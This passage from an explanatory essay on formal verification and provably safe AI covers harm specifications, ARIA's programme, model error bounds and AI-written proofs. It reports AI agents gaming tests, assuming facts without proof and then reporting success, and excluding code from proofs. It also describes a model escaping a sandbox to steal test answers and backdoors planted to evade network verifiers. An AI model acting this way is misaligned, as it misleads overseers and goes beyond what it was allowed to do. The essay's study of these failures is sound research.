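The specification is harder too. In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues say an action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different action would have led to a better one. Suppose outcomes have values from 0 to 1, and a household robot gives a patient the wrong pill, which leads to an outcome of 0.3. If the right pill would have led to 0.8, and the default is also 0.8, the robot has harmed the patient. The definition is simple to apply once someone has chosen the default, valued the outcomes and traced the consequences. Dalrymple and colleagues call doing this in a complex world model "to put it mildly, a challenge".

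People are the hardest thing to model. The authors doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both understandable and highly accurate. They suggest that the model specify a set of things people might do, and that the verifier confirm that the specification holds for each of them. Seshia and colleagues expected this kind of modelling to produce too many false alarms in traffic. If the set is broad, the guarantee is believable but may be impossible to obtain, because a pedestrian could always jump in front of the car. Narrowing the set makes a proof easier to find, but a real pedestrian may then do something the model leaves out.

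Deriving the model from physics would not remove the difficulty, because even with a perfect theory of physics, an AI could not tell whether a molecule is poisonous without detailed facts about human cells. The paper therefore proposes guarantees as one part of a portfolio that also includes testing, and says that limited successes, such as verified sensors and remote off-switches, would be worth having even if the more ambitious aims fail.

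### ARIA's move towards cybersecurity

The British programme shows which of these targets its funders thought they could reach soon. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder, put David Dalrymple, the framework's first author, in charge of it. ARIA (2024) planned to use advanced AI to help build a "gatekeeper" that understands the risks of other AI agents and keeps them within agreed limits, for example when they balance an electricity grid. An early version of the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, gave the aim as developing "the safety standards we need for transformational AI". Ammann recalls that the programme also aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through such gatekeepers.

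ARIA has since changed direction twice. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why the agency had called off its search for a team to develop specialised AI for the programme shortly before applications closed. General models had improved faster than Dalrymple expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work to software tools for modelling and proof. It then cancelled a planned funding round for uses involving physical systems and made cybersecurity the priority. According to the current version of ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI*, progress had disproved the agency's assumption that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. Ammann, who has taken over as director while Dalrymple stays on as an adviser, also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become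 less likely.

As of December 2026, ARIA is backing eight projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure. The targets range from systems that contain AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a post from within the agency, describes eight-week sprints, after which teams can adjust their ambitions. The approach is modelled on DARPA's work on the unmanned helicopter, and Kathleen Fisher, who led that programme, is now ARIA's chief executive. Dalrymple himself suggested a different demonstration, a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

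ARIA did not cite any failure of proofs about the world as a reason for the changes, so the changes are not evidence that such proofs are impossible. But they do mean that the programme's main demonstrations will be about software and hardware, leaving the harder claim, about the world, largely untested. Work on that claim continues on a smaller scale. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams developing languages for world models and certificates that a controller meets its specification within such a model. Ammann still hopes to extend the methods to energy, medical devices and climate models, but the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

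## Are the gaps found in chips and software wider for advanced AI?

The gaps are much wider when a proof is meant to show that an AI will not harm people, because nobody has a formal definition of harm or an accurate enough model of people. When the proof is about the software or hardware around the AI, the gaps are about as wide as they are for other chips and software. Critics of provably safe AI have mostly attacked proofs about harm, and supporters have often replied by defending proofs about software and hardware.

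### The gap that a proof closes

Krentsel and colleagues, who study software that AI agents write, distinguish three gaps:

- The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and the requirements they have written down.
- The model gap is the difference between the real world and the model of it.
- The evaluation gap exists when a check accepts a program that breaks the written requirements in some situation the model includes, usually because no test covered that situation.

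A sound proof closes the evaluation gap because it covers every situation in the model, but it does not narrow the requirement or model gaps. Cohn made much the same point about VIPER, but Krentsel and colleagues also explain when engineers can close those two gaps. The model of their 8-bit adder can include all 65,536 pairs of inputs, and the requirement fits on one line: for inputs *x* and *y*, the output must be the remainder of *x* + *y* after division by 256. Requirements about the circuit's speed, power consumption or heat tolerance would need a larger model, which could have gaps of its own.

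A processor's manual does for a whole chip roughly what that line does for the adder, by listing what each instruction must do. RSRE left resets out of VIPER's specification, but could have added them because everyone knew what a reset was. There is no comparable manual for "does not harm people". Krentsel and colleagues point out that people find it easier to judge a particular case than to state the rule behind their judgement, and that they often discover what they want only when a system does something else. For example, a company may realise that large refunds need human approval only after an AI agent has paid one out. Nobody can record a judgement on every possible case in advance, so a program that learns to predict people's judgements might match all the recorded ones and still be wrong about a new one.

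### The dispute over safe DNA

Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that DNA synthesis machines should not operate without a proof of safety. In a 2024 critique of such proposals, Andrew Dickson took this to mean a proof that a given sequence cannot hurt anyone, and argued that biologists are nowhere near able to supply one. A sequence might be dangerous as the genome of a virus or when inserted into human cells with gene-editing tools, and the specification would have to cover both. Dickson thought that predicting the effects of even one new virus would require simulating it inside a human body over several years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell of an especially simple type, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

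In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk given in a personal capacity, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) said that the proposal required "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Biologists do not know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, and a proof would also need quantum chemistry. This criticism comes from inside the field, since Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and maintains Hypothesis, a popular testing tool that can also verify some programs.

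Omohundro replied that he had something much simpler in mind. Many suppliers sell DNA synthesisers for a few thousand dollars with no controls on what the machines make, although the complete smallpox sequence is public. He would have each machine require a digital signature from a committee or a government database that had judged the sequence safe. The proof would show that the machine makes nothing without a valid signature and erases its secret keys if anyone tampers with it.

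This reply changes the claim. "The machine makes only signed sequences" is a property of software and electronics, and engineers could specify it about as precisely as they specify a processor. The specification needs no biology because the committee decides what is safe, but no proof about the machine can correct the committee's mistakes. Dickson had not misread the proposals, however, because some of their claims do depend on biology. The 2023 manifesto also proposed design software that produces only designs that are provably safe for humans, and the 2024 framework describes an AI that must show that the risk from each sequence is below a limit.

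People also have to choose the narrower property carefully, because equally sound proofs can provide very different protection. Suppose a machine provably refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens. An attacker might alter a few letters so that the sequence is no longer on the list but the virus still works. A machine that accepts only approved sequences would stop this attack, but it would also refuse harmless sequences that nobody has reviewed yet.

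Omohundro answers more generally that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be proved, instead of trying to prove things about systems they already have. For example, nobody can say in advance how long a program will take to solve a hard logical puzzle, but a designer can add a time limit and a safe fallback, and then prove that the program always responds in time.

He also denied that proofs about the physical world require simulating it, and gave the example of a weight on a spring. If the weight has mass *m*, speed *v* and distance *x* from its resting point, and the spring has stiffness *k*, then without friction the energy

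*E* = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*²

never changes. Since ½*mv*² cannot be negative, ½*kx*² can never exceed *E*, and so *x* can never exceed √(2*E*/*k*), however long the weight keeps moving. A proof of this sort about a virus would make Dickson's years of simulation unnecessary. It depends on finding some simple quantity that limits what the system can do, though, and nobody knows of one that limits what a new virus does to a human body.

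Software has the same difficulty when the specification is about harm to others. Another critic in the exchange thought it feasible to prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. But proving that the program never triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database server would require a model of that server and of everything else the program might reach over the internet.

### Rules that assume good faith

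Dickson argued that people can hope only for guarantees about rough approximations of AI behaviour over short periods. Omohundro answered that many of the world's roughly five million bridges have stood for centuries because engineers had reliable rules for building them. If someone wrote those rules in Lean, an AI that designs bridges could prove that each design obeys them, and anyone could check the proof.

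A critic replied that the rules work because the engineers who follow them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to collapse could look for a design that obeys every rule and collapses anyway. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practice would probably not withstand a powerful adversary, and took this as a reason to develop stricter rules and prove that designs follow them. But that makes the specification harder to write, because the rules would have to anticipate what a very capable adversary might try.

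This sort of failure can happen without hostility. Krentsel and colleagues describe an AI agent asked to speed up a key-value store, a program that keeps data and returns it on request. The agent's version was about six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but it did not store the data. The test program had calculated its data from a starting number, so the agent's version kept that number and recalculated each item when a test asked for it. The model of the data was wrong, because real data is not so predictable. The requirements were also incomplete. The researchers admit it had not occurred to them to write that a store must keep what its users put into it.

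A human programmer would probably have taken that requirement for granted. A chip's manual can omit a lot because its readers are trying to build a chip that works. An AI that searches widely for anything that passes the check needs a more complete specification, even for the same task.

### What a small modelling error does to a proved bound

Suppose that the specification is right, and that verifiers have proved that the probability of violating it in the model is at most *ε*. What this implies about the world depends on how closely the two agree. One measure of the disagreement is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the world give to any one event. Let *δ* be the total variation over the whole time that the system runs. Violating the specification is one of the events, so its probability in the world can exceed its probability in the model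 by at most *δ*:

real probability of violation ≤ *ε* + *δ*

Small errors add up over a long run. If the model and the world start from the same point, and the model's prediction of each next step is off by at most *η* in total variation, one can pair the two runs so that the chance of their separating at any given step is at most *η*. The chance that they separate within *n* steps is then at most *n* × *η*, and *δ* cannot be larger than that.

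Take an *ε* of one in a million, an error of at most 0.0001 per step, and 1,000 steps. The bound is

0.000001 + 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.100001,

or about 10 per cent. Dalrymple and colleagues' formula, which covers the case where *ε* is zero, gives 9.5 per cent for the same error and number of steps. Nearly all of the bound comes from the model. If the verifiers improved their proof until *ε* was zero, the bound would fall from 10.0001 per cent to 10 per cent. To get it down to two in a million, the modellers would have to reduce the error per step to one in a billion.

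It is hard to show that a model is that accurate. If the model treats an event as impossible, it takes about 30,000 observations without the event to be 95 per cent confident that its probability is below one in 10,000, and about three billion to be as confident that it is below one in a billion. The observations also have to come from the conditions in which people will use the system. Chips and people differ more in how easily such observations can be collected than in anything about the proofs. An engineer can watch a logic gate switch three billion times in a few seconds, but nobody can observe three billion people in the same situation responding to the same advice from an AI.

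The figure of 10 per cent is an upper limit. The real risk may be far smaller, because a model can be wrong about things that don't affect safety, such as the colours of passing cars in a traffic model. But attackers look for situations where a model's errors help them, so its average error is no guide to the risk they pose. Supporters of the 2024 framework reminded Dickson that it requires a limit on the probability of failure, not certainty. Dickson replied that for threats such as engineered viruses, where one failure may be enough, only a limit very close to zero would be interesting. If so, a limit of 10 per cent would be of little use, even if the proof of it were flawless.

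### Models that allow for everything

Verifiers can avoid *δ* by using the kind of model that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest for modelling people, which lists what might happen instead of predicting what will. If the list includes everything that can happen, *δ* is zero and the proved bound applies to the world unchanged. Verifiers must then show that the list is complete, which nobody can do by reasoning within the model. Hatfield-Dodds made this objection to world models in general, saying of the original problem that "you've just moved it around a bit". He would prefer researchers to ask directly what might go wrong and why they think it will not.

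Moving the problem is worthwhile if the new version is easier. For example, the proof that programs running on seL4 cannot change data without permission assumes nothing about what those programs try to do, so nobody has to predict their behaviour. The remaining assumptions are mainly about the hardware and the unproved parts of the kernel.

When a system involves people and vehicles, verifiers usually have to exclude some of their possible behavior to get a proof. In 2015 researchers published a formal verification of parts of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. Supporters of provably safe AI cite it, with some justice, as a proof about the physical world that engineers could use. But the researchers assumed that aircraft respond correctly to the system's advice and don't break down. No advice could guarantee that aircraft avoid a collision if pilots were free to ignore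 it.

Omohundro was more hopeful about completeness because physicists already have laws that agree with every experiment at everyday energies. Another critic observed that a physicist who knew only these laws could not work out in detail how water freezes. Engineers use separate approximations for bearings, fluids and circuits, and rely on experiments to find where each one fails.

Once someone discovers a gap, modelling more of the physics can help close it. To stop row-hammer attacks, which alter memory cells by accessing neighbouring ones, Omohundro suggested modelling the electrical behaviour of memory chips and having AI rewrite programs so that they provably never access memory in a harmful pattern. This might well work, but he could suggest it only because people had already discovered row-hammer.

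### Neural networks that were proved robust and then failed

A model gap can also arise inside the computer. Most proofs about neural networks are about robustness. For a picture that the network labels correctly, the verifier proves that the network will give the same label to every picture whose pixels differ from the original by no more than a set amount. The proof usually treats the network as a calculation with exact numbers, but real computers use floating-point numbers, which they round to a fixed number of digits after each operation.

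Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this rounding can make the verifier's conclusion false. They trained one small network to recognise handwritten digits and another to recognise objects in small colour photographs. Their attack worked as follows:

1. They darkened a test picture until MIPVerify, a well-known verifier, only just judged the network robust for it.
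2. They searched the permitted range for the altered picture on which the network was least confident.
3. They made random changes to that picture's pixels, each at most about two ten-millionths of the full brightness range, until the running program gave the wrong label.

The attack was tested on 32 pictures from each of two collections, using five ways of running the networks, for a total of 320 cases. It succeeded in 82 cases, including at least one for every collection and every way of running the networks. These pictures were artificially darkened, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports similar failures on unaltered test pictures.

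Some verifiers carefully allow for their own rounding errors, so that their results are correct for exact arithmetic. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that this is still not enough, because the deployed network does not use exact arithmetic. In floating point, the order of additions can change the result. With ordinary 64-bit numbers,

2^53 + 1 − 2^53 = 0, but 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 = 1,

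since 2^53 + 1 needs one more digit than the format has and rounds back to 2^53. A verifier generally does not know in which order a graphics processor will add up its numbers, and the order may change from one run to the next.

The researchers built backdoors by adding an artificial neuron that computes such a sum and, depending on the result, makes the network give wrong labels. One of their networks labelled 98.11 per cent of test digits correctly with 64-bit numbers and 0.11 per cent with 32-bit numbers. Another labelled 0.11 per cent correctly when it handled one picture at a time and 98.11 per cent when it handled ten, on the same graphics processor and with the same software. All eight verifiers they tested missed the backdoor that depends on precision. All eight also missed the best-hidden backdoor that depends on order, though it never activated in the environments they tried.

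Somebody has to plant a backdoor, so these experiments do not show how often an ordinary network behaves in ways its proof rules out. They are more relevant to provably safe AI than to most uses of verification, because proposals for it are supposed to work even if a hostile AI or supplier built the system.

Engineers know how to close this gap. Szász and colleagues expect sound verification to be possible if the hardware, the precision and the order of operations are fixed and the verifier follows them exactly. Jia and Rinard suggested restricting a network's numbers to multiples of a step large enough that rounding can remove every error. Either remedy limits the choice of hardware or software, and perhaps the speed. Both resemble the fix for the binary search, where the proof needed a model of the computer's actual arithmetic.

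Researchers have not yet settled on how to handle small numerical errors when verifying neural networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that earlier rules tolerated such errors, so the judges could in principle accept both one tool's proof of a property and another tool's refutation of it. In 2026 the judges ran every supposed counterexample in one fixed software environment and put borderline cases in a separate category. The organisers acknowledge that a borderline case might still give a different result on another computer.

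### How large a network verifiers can handle

Hatfield-Dodds said in 2024 that even a small language model, with a few billion weights (the numerical settings that training adjusts), was far too big for verification tools. The networks that these tools can handle have since grown. *Veriphi* (2026) describes the verification of a 105.8-million-weight network that plans the transport of Airbus equipment. For four of ten sample problems, the tool established, in an average of 2.6 seconds per problem, that changes of up to 5 per cent in the figures would not upset the plan. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), Vorobyov and Ilyushin computed guaranteed limits on the output of a network with just over a billion weights by dividing the work between two graphics processors.

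That network had only one hidden layer, and deeper networks are harder to verify. Suppose two inputs, *a* and *b*, each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, and the next adds the results. The answer is 2*a*, which lies between −2 and 2. A verifier that records only the range of each number calculates that *a* + *b* and *a* − *b* both lie between −2 and 2, and so gives a range of −4 to 4 for their sum. These limits are correct but twice as wide as necessary, and they can widen again at every layer until they are useless. Better methods track how the numbers depend on one another, which takes much more memory. Methods that always reach a definite answer split the problem into cases, and in the worst case the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Ladner and colleagues still call the verification of neural networks "an open problem".

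It is also unclear what a verifier should prove about a language model. A single calculation can cover infinitely many slightly brighter or darker versions of a picture. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) notes that this does not carry over to text, because words do not change by small amounts. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), a verifier that can only feed texts to a model and look at the answers must, in the worst case, try every text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words or word fragments, there are about 10^47 possible ten-item texts. The paper therefore recommends proving properties only for sets of texts with a regular structure that a verifier can describe without listing every text. Most chatbot conversations do not have such a structure.

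### Software and hardware around the AI

Tegmark and Omohundro mostly wanted to avoid proofs about neural networks, so these difficulties do little damage to their plan. In the exchange with Dickson, Omohundro said he aimed to protect software, cryptography and hardware from attacks by AI. Contrasting a chip with an AI is misleading for that purpose, because the verifier still checks a chip or a program. The AI is only one more source of inputs, and the formal model can allow it to do anything. The attackers who had full control of one partition on DARPA's helicopter were in a similar position.

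Some AI tasks start with a narrower requirement gap than VIPER's designers faced. Krentsel and colleagues observe that an agent improving an existing program has the old program as a guide to what people want, including decisions that nobody wrote down. Giving up on proof does not remove the gaps, because engineers who test an AI in a simulator also depend on their requirements and on the simulator's accuracy, and their tests cover fewer cases than a proof would.

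The value of such proofs depends on how much of the danger comes from the parts that people can verify. Dickson gave the example of the Perseverance rover, whose engineers used a verification tool to look for faults in the landing software. One analysis of Mars missions attributes about 20 per cent of the risk of failure to software, so even perfect software would have left about 80 per cent of the risk. Verified software might remove a larger share of the risk of an attack by an AI, since the attack would have to go through computers at many stages.

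Hatfield-Dodds also favours using AI to write verified software, but not as a replacement for making the AI itself safe. He doubts that explicit programs can match machine learning at the tasks it does best, so he expects people to go on using unverified networks. He also thinks a system that only answers questions will not stay that way, because someone will ask it which action to take next, have a robot carry out the answer, and repeat the process in a loop.

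Another participant in the exchange pointed out that a hostile AI might build its own equipment outside the protected infrastructure. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem and said his long-term designs require every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure. No proof about the infrastructure can establish that every AI runs on it.

Krentsel and colleagues discuss two incidents that suggest what verified software around an AI could and could not have prevented. In July 2026 an OpenAI model was taking a cybersecurity test inside a sandbox, an environment meant to cut it off from the internet. It exploited an unknown fault in the software through which the sandbox fetched packages, reached the internet, and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. Trying to prove that this software let only packages through might have exposed the fault.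 In a review of 141,006 test runs, Anthropic found three in which its Claude models had reached real companies' systems. The models were told that they had no internet access, but someone had set up the environment incorrectly. Even a valid proof would not have kept the models in if it assumed the correct settings.

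## What changes when AI writes the proofs?

When AI does the work of writing proofs, it removes the most common reason for leaving them unfinished and makes it practical to prove properties of the machine code that computers run. People still have to decide what a system should do and whether a model of it is accurate. Most of the faults that AI-written proofs missed in 2026 came from unstated requirements or from software that the proofs relied on but didn't cover.

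The work needed to write proofs played a part in several earlier disputes. Avra Cohn left the second VIPER proof unfinished partly because the remaining work did not seem worthwhile, Succinct's developers left gaps in routine arguments about 64-bit numbers, and for years nobody analysed WPA2's handshake and encryption together. Proofs that were easier to write would probably have helped in all three cases.

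Of the four points of failure, making proofs easier to produce helps most with proofs that cover less than the claim. It also helps with models that do not match the artifact, because it becomes practical to verify the compiled program instead of its source code. It does not directly help with wrong specifications. It puts more strain on proof checkers, since AI provers have already exploited bugs in the software around the checkers.

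### Eleven days for Fermat and six hours for FrodoKEM

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, and mathematicians expected that rewriting it for a proof assistant would take years. In 2026 dozens of Claude agents did it in 11 days. Anthropic reports that the agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs. An Anthropic researcher occasionally told them what to prove next.

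Nobody will read the proof's 13 million lines, but people can still be confident in the result because Lean checked the proof, which uses only the three standard axioms, and a comparator confirmed that the theorem matched the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem already in Mathlib. Comparing the statements was easy because Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line and mathematicians had long agreed on what it says. Few programs have such a short and widely agreed statement of what they should do.

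The savings for software are also large, though the evidence is thinner. *The Prover Is the Judge* describes how an engineer at the German security company secunet supervised AI agents that wrote security software and proved properties of it. One program implemented FrodoKEM, a post-quantum method of agreeing on a secret key. The agents needed about six hours of supervision, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, for a comparable program and proof. The human time therefore fell by a factor of about 40, or about 20 counting the time spent reviewing the results and preparing the agents' instructions. A single comparison with a junior developer is weak evidence for an exact ratio, and the paper presents it as illustrative only.

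With AI, some people are using methods they had given up on. About ten years ago, a researcher at zkSecurity read a paper on writing programs directly in assembly language and proving them correct, but was put off by the manual labour of the proofs. AI agents now write the assembly code and the Lean proofs. In *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, Gavran (2026) points out that AI has also increased the demand for proofs, because programmers understand less of the code that AI writes for them and need another assurance that it works.

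### How a fuzz test becomes a theorem

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with Theorem, a verification start-up. Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries in OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing such software. The collaborators started from the existing fuzz harnesses, so they did not have to write a specification for each library.

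A harness *h* feeds a string of bytes *x* to the library. If a fuzzer sees no crashes, it has established that

*h*(*x*) runs without crashing, for each *x* that the fuzzer tried.

To turn the test into a theorem, one keeps the harness and replaces the list of tried inputs with all of them:

*h*(*x*) exits normally, for every *x* shorter than 64 MB.

The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. Exiting normally means that the program does not crash, misuse memory or fail an assertion (a check that programmers have written into the code), according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The theorems cover 239 harness entry points and hold within a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

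An invented example shows why an attempted proof can find what a fuzzer misses. Suppose a library reads a 32-bit length *n* from a file and copies *n* bytes into a space of 4,096 bytes, where they follow an 8-byte header. To make sure they fit, the library first checks that

*n* + 8 ≤ 4,096.

If *n* is 4,294,967,290, the sum exceeds the 32-bit limit and wraps round to 2. The check passes and the library writes billions of bytes into a small space. Only eight values of *n* cause this, so a fuzzer choosing lengths at random would hit one about once in 537 million tries. Real fuzzers deliberately try extreme values and would find this fault much sooner, but that shortcut doesn't work for every fault. A prover has to show that the bytes fit for every *n* that passes the check. It can't do so here, and the step where the proof fails leads directly to the eight bad values.

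Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them, according to OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). One was a buffer overflow (a write past the end of a block of memory) in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. These finds are valuable even if one doubts the proofs. Keles (2026) observes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that a person can review and understand a bug report, whereas a claim about every possible input depends on definitions and models that are hard to check.

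OpenNET reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines of Rocq, with about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. Keles puts the project at a billion lines. Either total is too long for people to read, so they have to rely entirely on the checker.

The theorems are modest by comparison. A decompression library that returned an empty file for every input could satisfy its theorem, because it would never crash. As with OSS-Verify, the theorems also cover only the calls that the harness makes. Claude proved a stronger theorem about the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library. It showed that the code conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the zlib data format, which already described what the code was supposed to do.

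### Proofs about binaries that few people run

Verifying compiled code, as seL4's binary proofs do, removes the compiler from the trusted computing base. It also requires only one model of the processor instead of a model of each programming language.

But a proof about a binary protects users only if they run that binary. Claude's proofs concern programs compiled for RISC-V and linked with musl, a small version of the C standard library. Anthropic acknowledges that most users run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with glibc, a more complicated version. When developers fix a bug in the source code, users on every processor benefit, but the theorem does not cover the x86 and ARM binaries, which could still fail because their compiler output and library code are different.

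*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports that two firms began trying to close this gap in mid-September. The work is much harder on x86. Before a simple C program reaches its own first line, glibc on x86 typically executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl on RISC-V. The function that compares two pieces of text has 14 instructions in musl, including 4 jumps. The version that glibc selected for the firms' processor has 316, including 45 jumps.

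The firms have published what they believe is the first machine-checked proof about a complete run of such a program under Linux. The proof covers every run, but only on the processor model in their own test machine, and it assumes that every request for memory succeeds and that nothing outside interferes with the program. The theorem still holds if the program crashes while glibc is starting up. The program also contains its own copy of glibc, whereas most programs load a shared copy when they start. The developers state these limits openly, and the limits show that even a proof about machine code can depend on conditions very different from those on an ordinary user's computer.

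Verifiers also have to trust their description of how Linux treats a running program. A version of zlib that AI agents wrote in Lean and proved correct shows what can go wrong in software that a proof takes for granted. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzzing the program revealed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program needs. The proof covered the zlib program but not the runtime, which a proof about the whole compiled program would have had to include.

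### Two old bugs put back into Signal

On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof Code. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, write that its agents produced over three million lines of Lean to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging service Signal "down to machine instructions". Press reports put the total at more than six million lines.

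Schock's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), a German news article, reports that experts decided what to prove and AI agents wrote the proofs. The work took four weeks, and people had to review only about one per cent of the code. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the proofs cover a harness program that sets up sessions between two people and exchanges messages, not the whole of libsignal, the library behind the Signal app. A headline announcing that AI had proved Signal secure would therefore have overstated the result.

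DeepMind also tested its specification. Schock reports that the researchers put two previously fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the code, and that the system produced a machine-checked proof that each faulty version was insecure. This test matters more than the number of lines. If a proof still succeeds after someone adds a bug to the program, the specification is too weak to rule out that bug. Fonseca and colleagues used the same idea on IronFleet, and it would also have exposed the gap in Kobeissi's ChaCha20 example.

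Two bugs are a small sample, though, and people knew about both beforehand. The test shows that the specification excludes those two faults, but it gives little evidence that the specification covers requirements nobody has thought of.

### Defects that survived 49,280 proof obligations

The secunet project offers the best evidence of what defects can remain after an AI finishes its proofs, because its author then looked for them and described them. The agents wrote in SPARK, a restricted form of the programming language Ada. SPARK's verifier, GNATprove, breaks the task into proof obligations, such as showing that an index always lies inside its array, and it proved all 49,280 of them.

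That total combines strong guarantees with weak ones. The obligations include functional correctness for hash functions, the AES cipher and the X25519 key exchange. For every post-quantum algorithm and every network protocol, they establish only that the program never overflows, reads outside an array or uses a value it has not set. Two of those parts were free of such errors and still computed the wrong thing.

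One was FrodoKEM, which spreads a secret message over 64 numbers. The smallest parameter set uses a 128-bit message, so each number carries two bits. The larger sets use 192-bit and 256-bit messages, which need three and four bits per number, but the agent's program always used two. GNATprove had proved every obligation, and the program passed the official test data for the smallest set. The test data for the larger sets exposed the mistake.

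*The Prover Is the Judge* presents this as a correct proof of a wrong specification. That slightly overstates what was proved, because the FrodoKEM proof obligations covered only run-time errors and no theorem specified what the encoding should produce. A complete specification might have caught the mistake, but the agent would have written that too, and if it had misread the standard the same way, it could have proved that two bits were always right.

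The other defect was in SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. Each side calculates its encryption keys by joining several values and applying a hash function:

the standard: HASH(*K* ‖ *H* ‖ *X* ‖ *session*)

the agent's program: HASH(*K* ‖ *X* ‖ *H* ‖ *session*)

The agent had swapped two values used to calculate the encryption keys. Every proof obligation still held, and the opening handshake succeeded because it does not use these keys. But the first encrypted message failed when the program connected to OpenSSH, the most common SSH implementation. Two computers running the agent's program would have calculated the same wrong keys and communicated without error, so only a test against software written by somebody else could reveal the fault.

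The agent also cheated while working on ML-KEM. When it failed to prove some obligations, it inserted commands that make GNATprove assume a fact without proof, and then reported success. The supervisor noticed and added a rule against this to the agent's written instructions. The agent stopped doing it but later excluded code from the proof in many places. An automatic ban on such exclusions was impractical because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to be excluded.

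People have caused this failure too, although the study treats it as peculiar to AI. Cryspen's build system, as people had set it up, also admitted modules without checking their proofs. But an agent can take this shortcut many times in an afternoon, and will tend to unless acceptance depends on a complete proof. Such shortcuts are among the easiest faults to find, since a simple search reveals every one, while a missing requirement is much harder to find.

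### Can AI write the specifications too?

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that specification and modelling are now the bottleneck. Their example is a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before anyone can prove it correct, somebody has to decide whether items must leave in the order they arrived, whether the computer can run out of memory, and which operations another part of the program may interrupt. These choices depend on what the queue is for, so a prover cannot settle them through more reasoning.

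AI systems can write plausible formal descriptions of software, and these are often useful. Boris Cherny, who leads development of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, had Claude describe some of the company's software in Lean and got 16 proposed bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. People also find faults by writing down requirements. Category Labs, a blockchain company, found a bug in one of its designs within weeks of starting a proof, before anyone had written the program. But finding bugs this way does not show that the description is faithful or that no other bugs remain.

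The measurements that Tolmach and Klaus collect suggest that AI systems often fail to model real programs accurately. When researchers asked Claude to model how Etcd, a distributed database, keeps its servers in agreement, it produced essentially the textbook version of the protocol. The model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading AI systems, such models scored nearly 100 per cent for correct syntax and about 46 per cent for agreement with the real program.

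A second group of researchers gave AI tools mathematical steps, some of them deliberately wrong, to translate into Lean. One wrong step was "3^*x* = 5, so 3^(*x*+2) = 51", where the right answer is 3² × 5 = 45. One tool declared *x* to be a natural number. No such power of 3 equals 5, so the premise could never be true and the false step became vacuously provable. The tools that were best at translating correct statements made false steps provable most often. An AI trained to produce statements it can prove may learn to quietly repair false claims that a verifier needs to catch.

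In another study, an agent wrote Lean versions of graduate-level mathematics. Lean accepted 89.5 per cent of them as well formed, but only 60.5 per cent were faithful to the original. The other 29 per cent passed Lean's check but had a different meaning from the original.

### Who checks an AI's specification?

Another AI can help check whether formal statements are faithful. An AI agent found the vacuous SLTI theorem in the SP1 files that Gunton reviewed. However, in a study of specifications for Rust programs, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications. Suppose a judge with that miss rate reviewed the Lean statements just mentioned and approved every faithful one. Out of 100 statements, it would approve 60.5 faithful ones and about 7 unfaithful ones, so roughly one in ten approved statements would be wrong. This is only an illustration, because the miss rate and the share of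 faithful statements come from different tasks. Adding a second judge would help less if it misread the same sentences as the first.

Verifiers can do better by taking the specification from something the AI did not write. The specification was a harness for the 123 libraries, a published standard for zlib, and a statement in a library for Fermat's Last Theorem. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes software that takes a program in Rocq and generates the theorem that any correct translation into Lean must satisfy. The AI translating the program cannot weaken this theorem because the software writes it. Theorem argues that the method will extend to much of programming, since many new features are rearrangements of existing ones. That argument seems right for translating a program or making it faster, but it is less convincing for a feature without precedent.

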